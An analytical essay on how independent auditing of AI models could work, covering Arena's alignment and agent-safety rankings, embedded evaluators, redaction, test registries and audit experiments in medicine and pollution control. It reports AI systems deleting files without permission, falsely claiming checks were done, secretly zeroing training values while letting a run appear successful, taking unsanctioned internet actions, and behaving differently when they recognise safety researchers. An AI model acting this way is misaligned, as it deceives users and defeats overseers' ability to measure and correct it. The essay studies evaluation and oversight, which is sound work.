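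Evaluators can publish damaging findings about named models. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple.

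### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Publishing a coding score is harmless, but publishing a prompt that gets a model to help make a pathogen would let anyone use that prompt. Publication could also endanger users of other models, since Zou found that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred from one model to another. An evaluation platform's owner therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold some details, at least until developers have fixed the problem.

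The same reason could be a pretext for protecting a customer. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing material was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact an auditor's finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

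An owner can usually withhold the method of an attack and still publish the model's name, the type of harm, and the numbers of trials and failures. Publishing these still carries some risk, because criminals can use them to see which model is easiest to misuse. But once a model is public, criminals can find this out themselves, so keeping the failure rate secret probably protects the developer's sales more than the public.

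### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena launched its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026, the same day it announced its latest funding. It argued that fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. The index compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work, counting unauthorised actions, false attributions and deceptive claims that a task was finished. Arena found that newer generations of models behaved better, but that even frontier models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't.

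Arena assigns a model to each session at random for its agent rankings. If the index uses the same sessions, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks, so no model looks worse just because people with riskier projects choose it.

Deceptive claims are harder to count than votes, because a deceived user may be satisfied. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced some of the numbers in a training process with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Someone who read only the agent's summary would have had no reason to complain. Evaluators therefore have to compare what the agent told the user with the record of what it did, but they don't have to prove that the agent meant to deceive. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for accounts that would give the user a false picture when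 the agent had the accurate information available, such as omitting an error or reporting that an untested program works.

Checking 90,000 sessions this way almost certainly requires AI judges, which have biases. Eight days before launching the index, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If a judge also favoured other models from its developer, Arena's choice of judge could affect the ranking, even unintentionally. Using judges from several developers and having people check a sample of their decisions would reduce this risk.

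OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 placed sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers.

The order was different for coding ability. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered 69 models on November 22, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, Claude Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol 13th, each at its highest effort setting. Grok 4.7 was not in the top 15. The comparison is rough because the rankings are six weeks apart and cover different sets of models, and Fable's ninth place on the Alignment Index may be for an older version. But it is consistent with the contest's finding that more capable models aren't necessarily safer.

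If Arena divided the 90,000 sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300. That is enough to measure misconduct that happens in 1% of sessions, but it gives only about a 3% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000. The sessions also come mostly from people who want help with ordinary work, so the index provides little evidence of what a model would do for a terrorist. Arena normally ranks only models that the public can already use, so the index comes too late to inform decisions about whether to release them.

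### Who pays Arena, and what readers can conclude

Arena named no customers when it launched its paid evaluation service, and Sacra could only infer that frontier developers supplied much of the revenue. This information doesn't show whether developers near the top of the Alignment Index pay Arena more than those near the bottom.

Payment alone wouldn't show bias. OpenAI's models may have ranked highly because they behaved well, and the developers ranked below OpenAI may also be customers. It would be better to compare paying and non-paying developers whose models performed equally well in another evaluator's tests, and to investigate if the paying developers consistently ranked higher on Arena. Outsiders can't make this comparison unless they know who pays.

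### Arena's test of dangerous requests

On December 3, 2026, Arena published a separate safety ranking that tests whether agents will carry out dangerous requests. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports that Arena chose 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran every request five times on each of 15 models in an environment cut off from the internet, and other AI models judged whether the tested model had helped.

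On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model eventually refused but had already taken some action. An evaluator that looked only at the final reply would count these cases as safe.

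The repeated runs also show why the number of independent trials matters. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts on 68.3% of requests. If its attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 95%. The model evidently refuses some requests nearly every time and usually accepts others, so repeating a request provides less information than trying a new one. If a model refused in all 3,675 runs, the safer calculation would apply the rule of thumb to only the 735 different requests, giving an upper limit of 0.4% on the failure rate. Counting every run would lower that limit to 0.08%.

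All 15 models have open weights. Arena called the ranking a preview and said it would test closed models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, in the same way. It may have started with open models because a tester can run them without sending dangerous requests to another company's servers. But the closed models include those of the biggest developers, whose business matters most to an evaluation company. If Arena publishes those models' failure rates by name and in the same detail, it will give better evidence of its independence than a promise of neutrality would.

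### Models that recognise the tester

Most Arena voters are unknown to the models they judge, but safety auditors may be well known. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues describe in detail Transluce's August 2026 finding that models treat users differently depending on who they appear to be. They used 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude each user's email address and a short note with the user's name and work.

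With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. The effects were larger for some individuals. Compared with ordinary users, Claude gave substantive help with borderline harmful requests 8.1 percentage points more often when it believed it was talking to Amanda Askell, who leads the work on its character at Anthropic, and 13 points less often when it believed it was talking to the linguist Emily Bender. An auditor's name could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is for the public.

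Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest effects. Differences of a few points are small compared with the gap between Inkling 2 Small and M3.1 Flash, and Zhong and colleagues don't consider the behaviour they saw obviously harmful. But a change of one or two points, which would hardly affect a coding score, could completely hide a failure that occurs in 1% of uses.

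Claude mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials, so auditors couldn't rely on reading the model's reasoning to detect this. Of 24 models from several developers, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour when the user was Askell than when it was an ordinary user. Auditors can use anonymous accounts, but a model may still recognise the style of a test.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are looking. Arena's index comes close to this by using real sessions. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Deliberate attacks can reveal dangers that ordinary users haven't yet encountered, so they complement data from real sessions.

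### Whether developers act on the findings

Developers advertise good rankings, but they rarely respond publicly to bad safety findings. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer to 154 of those 179 (86%).

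The Belfer Center researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. Companies sometimes fix flaws quietly, or fix them without crediting the evaluator, so the share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%. But readers can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, so a developer that fixes its flaws quietly gets no credit. Policymakers did little to make up for this. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 hazards had influenced policy, but only one case involved binding action.

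## What independence requires of an outside auditor

A developer can ignore a published safety finding, but it may also be able to prevent publication or discourage the auditor from looking. Payment is only one source of this influence. An auditor that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and an auditor with full access may have signed a contract that keeps its findings secret. Independence has at least six parts: money, governance, choice of method, access, freedom to publish, and safety from retaliation. An auditor that lacks one of these can mislead readers even if it is strong on the other five.

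### Terms proposed in 2025 and 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of groups that test AI models. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published its AEF-1 standard on December 4, 2025. AEF-1 is a checklist of minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations.

The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on September 18, 2026 sets five conditions for evaluators embedded in a developer:

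- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them reveal where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- Developers should not retaliate against them.
- Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

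The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms and links to early uses by Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

Six days earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic chose to invite its evaluators.

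OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors on September 22. The table compares the main terms. OpenAI's column combines that document, as described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), with the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November.

| | Forum's letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
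| Money and governance | No ownership by a frontier developer, no other significant business with one, no reward that depends on the findings | No equity in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts, and cooling-off periods |
| Choice of method | Protection for any reasonable choice | Evaluators check practices, commitments and training | OpenAI names four areas, and assessors reach their own conclusions |
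| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments | Employee-like | Partial ("grey box") access for testing safeguards, and a secure on-site workspace |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | Evaluators may publish, but Anthropic may redact some material | Developers get time to fix problems first and may request redactions |

### Donors, owners and future employers

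An auditor funded by charity can still have a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor gives it $10 million a year and owns $2 billion of shares in a developer. A report that lowers the share price by 1% would cost the donor $20 million, twice the annual gift. The auditor can notice this without the donor saying anything. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

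Donors can also push the other way. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the growth of many of the Forum's 12 member organisations to money that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, gave with the stated aim of reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A donor who fears such a catastrophe may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Publishing donors' stakes would help readers judge the pressure from those stakes, and relying on many donors, none of them essential, would reduce both kinds of pressure.

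A competitor of the developer being tested might own the evaluator. If Google owned 40% of a company that tested OpenAI's models, the company would have no reason to flatter OpenAI and some reason to treat it harshly. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. The Forum's letter is stricter and rules out ownership or governance by any frontier developer.

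Individual auditors may also hope to work for the company they are examining. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the developer and, midway through the evaluation, offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check would miss this because it doesn't cover pending job offers, recent employment or past consulting. The letter would forbid an offer made on condition of a good report, but even without that condition, the evaluator might write a kinder report because he wants the job.

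Bak-Coleman's real examples are less troubling. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Past employment is weak evidence of bias, since people who leave a company are often among its strongest critics. Excluding former employees would also remove much of the expertise auditors need. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Many people who have done those jobs learned them at a developer.

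Auditors could agree to a cooling-off period, during which they can't work for a developer for two years after auditing it. A lucrative job offer from that developer would then have much less influence on the report. This rule doesn't exclude former employees of AI developers, so someone who recently left OpenAI could still audit Google.

The Forum also has a conflict of interest, because its members helped write a standard they will have to meet. They know what is practical, but they are unlikely to adopt a rule that would disqualify them.

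### Who chooses the question

An auditor with secure funding and full editorial control may still be answering a question the developer chose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, lists confirming a developer's claims and adding independent methods as separate benefits of outside assessment (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of a list of 1,000 harmful requests. An auditor repeats the test and gets the same result, so the claim is true. But if every request on the list is a single question, the test doesn't measure how well the safeguards stop an attacker who spreads a request over several conversations.

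OpenAI's definitions of "safety claim" and "safety case" would make this gap easier to see. A safety claim is a specific assertion that evidence can test. It should include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The definitions partly address Cotra's complaint that companies don't make standardised claims for auditors to check.

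OpenAI wants assessors to go beyond confirming its claims by identifying risks it may have missed and examining whether its training methods reward models for deception or for getting around restrictions. But it also chose the four areas and has offered advice on method. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended ways to design valid tests and pointed out that many older evaluations treated models like chatbots. This advice is useful because a test built for a chatbot can miss what an agent does with its tools, but auditors who learn their methods from developers may overlook the same dangers that developers do.

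Governments can also require audits that address the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, but the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even honest auditors could not have fixed that by doing the required audits more carefully. A contract with a developer could avoid the same problem by reserving perhaps a third of the auditors' time for questions they choose themselves.

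### When access replaces payment

Permission to test the next model can influence an unpaid auditor much as a fee would. Suppose an auditor hopes to test six more models, each worth 10 points to it in influence and reputation. Publishing a harsh finding instead of a softened one earns it 5 points but raises the chance of losing all future access from 5% to 20%. The added expected loss is 15% of 60, or 9 points, so the auditor softens the finding. If its contract guarantees access to the next three models whatever it reports, only the other three are at risk. The added expected loss falls to 4.5 points, so the auditor publishes the harsh finding.

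Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address developers' use of future access as leverage. The Forum tries to address it in its letter by asking for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. But funding doesn't replace access, and a developer that declines to renew an agreement can always give a reason other than the report. A guarantee of access to several models would be easier to enforce than a ban on retaliation, which depends on proving the developer's motive.

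The quality of access also matters. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents "can't get anything done", just like an auditor given none. Auditors mainly need to talk to the people who built the model, but working beside those people makes it harder to criticise them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and come to see them almost as friends. Edwards, the Newcastle law professor, calls Amodei's arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

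Cultural capture means that auditors come to share the outlook of the people they examine, even if nobody pressures them. Editorial control doesn't prevent it, because captured auditors sincerely believe what they write. One remedy is to limit how long an auditor can stay with one developer. The United States sets such a limit for the resident inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants, and Bak-Coleman thinks the embedding proposals borrow from the resident inspector model. Rotation would sacrifice some of the knowledge AI auditors build up about a developer's systems, but overlapping terms could preserve much of it.

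### Redaction and delay

Developers have good reasons to keep private some of what they show auditors. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material on the public's behalf and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Amodei accepts that Anthropic's own long reports are no substitute for outside review. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

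Amodei would let Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". If a developer had to accept publication of everything an auditor saw, it would show the auditor much less, and readers could learn less than they would from a redacted report. But Edwards has reason to doubt that redaction will stay a technical matter, because "proprietary" could describe almost anything inside a company, including evidence that its safeguards don't work.

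The Forum's letter narrows the permitted grounds for redaction to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Because intellectual property remains on the list, a developer and an auditor could both accept the letter and still disagree about whether to redact a particular paragraph. It therefore matters who decides. Anthropic reserves a right to redact, while OpenAI's principles let developers request redactions, which implies that an assessor could refuse. OpenAI's pilot also has a procedure for resolving disputes, and the independence of that procedure will matter more than the wording of the principles.

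Delay can be justified too, and security researchers routinely give companies time to repair a flaw before disclosing it. But the delay has to be short compared with the life of a model. If a developer has 90 days to fix each finding and replaces its models every 60, every report will describe a model it has already replaced. Auditors could avoid this by delaying only the details of how an attack works.

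### Account bans and lawsuits

Many people who find flaws have no agreement with the developer. A researcher who tests a chatbot's safeguards through an ordinary account may break the terms of service, and the developer can close the account or threaten to sue. Such researchers can suddenly lose their ability to work even if the developer neither funds nor manages them.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer outside researchers a legal and technical safe harbour. Developers would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow reasonable disclosure rules, and would protect their accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that a developer couldn't favour friendly ones, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

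Red-teaming can be hard to distinguish from misuse. A red-teamer and a criminal may both ask a model for instructions to make a pathogen, and the developer's monitoring software detects only the request. Developers can solve this for researchers they know by approving them in advance. Other researchers can appeal a ban and regain their accounts once they explain the work, but a ban of several weeks may already have ended a study. Safe harbour is also limited because one developer's promise doesn't bind anyone else, so a third party whose data a test exposed could still sue.

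Embedded evaluators have permission to test, but they have signed confidentiality agreements, and a developer might claim that an unwelcome report violated those agreements. In its letter, the Forum therefore asks developers to limit the scope of the agreements and to protect evaluators against retaliatory lawsuits. A small nonprofit might withdraw a correct finding because it couldn't afford to defend it in court.

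### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research is one example of such terms in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR called the access unprecedented and that it included benchmark scores for unreleased models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace near the end of this period.

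METR took no payment from Anthropic. It is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to mitigate. Anthropic did supply free tokens, the units in which companies charge for use of a model, and METR mostly used them to analyse data for the study. But developers have also given METR tokens that it uses for its wider research and engineering, and they could withdraw this benefit after a report they disliked.

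METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, partly because its main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores, fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

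Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

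This right to point out the gaps protects readers from the silent omissions that a test registry is meant to prevent. Readers know that most of the key evidence is missing and can be sceptical, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the redactions imply that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put these interpretations together.

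Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. Since Amodei wants AI development to slow down, this is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, and an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the decision. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

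The headline result is only modest evidence that METR could publish something unwelcome, because Amodei had already named accelerating AI research as a reason for slowing down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published under the same redaction terms, is better evidence. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

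*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, both of which METR had read. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only an auditor with access to the private version could have made this correction, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

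### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On November 16, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

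Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge of September 12. The pilot may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors. OpenAI cited the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

"Employee-level" access is a vague promise, since most employees can't see everything. The letter's comparison with senior staff who do similar risk assessments is more precise, because an auditor can ask what those people can open and whom they can question. METR's work at both companies may also strengthen its position, since it can continue at one if the other refuses to renew its access.

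### When a platform stands in between

A shared platform could strengthen several parts of independence. Twenty auditors testing models from five developers would need 100 separate agreements, but only 25 if each auditor and developer signed one with the platform. Small groups without lawyers could then get the same terms as METR. The platform could also route tests through its own accounts, so that a developer wouldn't know which auditor to ban and a model would be less likely to recognise a famous tester.

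The platform could also choose the auditors, who would have less reason to soften their findings than auditors chosen by a developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* criticizes safety claims for relying entirely on developers' own evaluations or on outside assessors the developers select. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes and uninvited researchers also test models, but Anthropic and OpenAI did choose their own embedded evaluators. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence.

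But whoever accredits auditors can also exclude them, and a platform that carries their reports may be able to block a report. Suppose an auditor working directly for a developer reports only 70% of its damaging findings because it fears losing access, and the developer lets 80% of those reports through. Readers see 56% of the findings. If a platform shields auditors so well that they report 95%, but its owner blocks 20% of the reports before they reach the developer, who still lets through 80% of the rest, readers see 61%. If the owner blocks 30%, readers see only 53%, fewer than they would without the platform.

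The calculation assumes that the owner and the developer make unrelated decisions. If the owner mostly blocks reports the developer would have blocked anyway, it does less additional harm. Readers are worst off when the owner has secrets of its own, such as a flaw in its tests, because it may then suppress findings that the developer would have allowed.

If every auditor works through one platform, a developer can shut them all out by leaving it. With separate contracts, METR would keep its access to a developer that fell out with Apollo Research. A developer's threat to leave the platform also puts pressure on the owner to restrain its most critical auditors. Auditors will be safer from this pressure if they can keep direct agreements with developers as well, and if they can publish elsewhere any report the owner rejects.

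## Rules that limit an owner's control over reporting

An auditor's freedom to publish elsewhere stops an owner from suppressing the auditor's report, but the owner can still hide tests that nobody else knows about. Readers need a list of the tests that took place to notice that a result is missing.

### Registering a test before it starts

Each entry in a test registry has to fix everything the owner could later adjust to get a better score, including the model version, its safeguards, the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If the owner registers only that it will test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, it can run the test five ways and publish the most favorable result. Somebody other than the owner should keep the registry, because the owner could otherwise delete embarrassing entries.

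An owner can evade a registry by doing an informal trial run, which an inspector could detect only by checking the developer's logs of who used the model. A registry also doesn't prevent an owner from using a test that was too easy from the start. Its main drawback is the loss of secrecy, since competitors may learn from an entry that an unreleased model exists and what its developer is worried about.

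Sealed entries would avoid most of that cost. The developer puts the entry through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Changing one word of the file would change the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that produces the same one. When the result is due, the developer publishes the file and anyone can check it against the string. (Outsiders could hash likely guesses until one matched, so the developer first adds a long random number to the file.)

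A developer can commit to a model version in the same way, by hashing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An auditor with access to the weights can later check that the released model is the one that took the test. This would have exposed the difference between the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena and the one it released. But the method has several gaps:

- It doesn't prove which model is answering customers, because they see only the answers.
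- A model with the same weights can behave differently if the developer changes its instructions, filters or tools, so the commitment has to cover those too.
- Rounding the weights to run the model more cheaply also changes the string, so a mismatch doesn't prove deception.
- A developer can commit to 27 versions and reveal only the best, unless the rules make it reveal them all.

Cryptography can also protect the auditors' verdicts. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that breaks a model's written reasoning into pieces for software, other AI models and human experts to judge. Auditors put up money that they can lose for bad judgments, and they submit sealed votes so that nobody can copy them. A blockchain records the decisions so that they can't be altered. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the system reaches correct verdicts even if 30% of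 participants are dishonest. In their experiments it was right 72.4% of the time, so the permanent record would still contain many wrong verdicts. Votes backed by more money also count for more, which could help a rich developer that secretly funded auditors.

### What happened when drug trials had to register

In medicine, US law requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

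Trial registration appears to have changed what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after registration began, only two (8%) did. A researcher who has publicly named the main outcome can't easily switch to whichever outcome looks best. Registration may not have caused the whole drop, because ordinary treatment was also improving, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

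Registration spread slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combines 19 earlier studies, estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the median reporting time fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020. The 2020 figure may be too low, because the slowest trials from that year might not have reported yet.

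Many sponsors did not meet the duty to publish. Researchers at the University of Oxford checked more than 4,000 trials covered by the law and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all (InSight+'s *Reporting trial results* (2020)). HealthExec reports that 1,523 trials had no results and that sponsors with many trials complied more often. The researchers, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, concluded in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (2020) that compliance was not improving, probably because regulators weren't enforcing the law.

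In March, the American drug regulator, the FDA, messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose trial results appeared to be missing or incomplete (FDA, 2026). It had found no results for 29.6% of eligible studies, and it can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day (Clinical Leader, *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results*, 2026). But it didn't issue its first public notice of noncompliance until 2021, 14 years after Congress passed the reporting law (Hogan Lovells, *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, 2026).

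Even so, the registry made it possible to count the missing results, which nobody can do for AI safety tests. An AI registry would need tighter rules. A tester could run an AI evaluation many times in the 21 days allowed for registering a drug trial, so registration has to come before the first question. Many models would be out of use before a one-year reporting deadline passed, so the deadline should be shorter. It should also run from the start of the test, because an owner could otherwise delay reporting a bad result indefinitely by calling the test unfinished.

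The maximum fine for reporting a drug trial's results late is $3.65 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. It might work better to hide all of a model's scores, including the flattering ones, until the overdue result appears. The registry's keeper should trigger this penalty, since a platform owner would hesitate to impose it on a large customer.

### The Gujarat experiment

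A registry can't show whether a published result is true. In Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a set of rules meant to make auditors honest (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit cost up to about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

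The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

- A lottery assigned each factory its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
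- In the second year, auditors whose figures had matched the repeat measurements best earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also measured pollution at factories under the old rules. The table shows how often readings for airborne particles fell just within the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
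| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors.

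Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the drop at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely closed factories that were slightly over the limit but often acted against those more than ten times over it, so honest audits mainly threatened the worst polluters. The size of the drop is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for much of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

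The experiment can't show which rule mattered most, because each factory got either all the new rules or none. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules support one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and still do nothing if no one repeated their measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still win business without the lottery. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

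Gujarat adopted the lottery and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but by 2019 it hadn't introduced repeat measurements on site, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The statewide scheme may therefore work less well than the experiment did.

### Would it work with a handful of AI developers?

A lottery removes an auditor's reason to please a developer only if the two are unlikely to be matched again soon. With 40 equally likely auditors and a new draw each year, an auditor has a 7% chance of being assigned to a particular developer at least once in the next three years. With four auditors, the chance is 58%, so an auditor still has reason to please the developer. A lottery could also send a team of cybersecurity specialists to test for biological risks. Separate draws for each type of test would prevent this, but would leave fewer auditors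 in each draw.

An auditor needs far longer to learn a frontier developer's systems than to measure a factory's smoke. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors must do such learning up front, as in financial auditing, assignments should last more than a year. The developer might also cite security to reject its randomly assigned auditor, and repeated rejections would in effect let it choose its own.

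Repeat tests deter cheating less when each auditor writes only a few reports. If a checker repeats the tests behind a random 20% of reports, the chance of checking at least one falsified report is 89% for an auditor who falsifies ten, but 36% for one who falsifies two. Because there are so few frontier models, checkers could instead repeat some of the tests behind every report.

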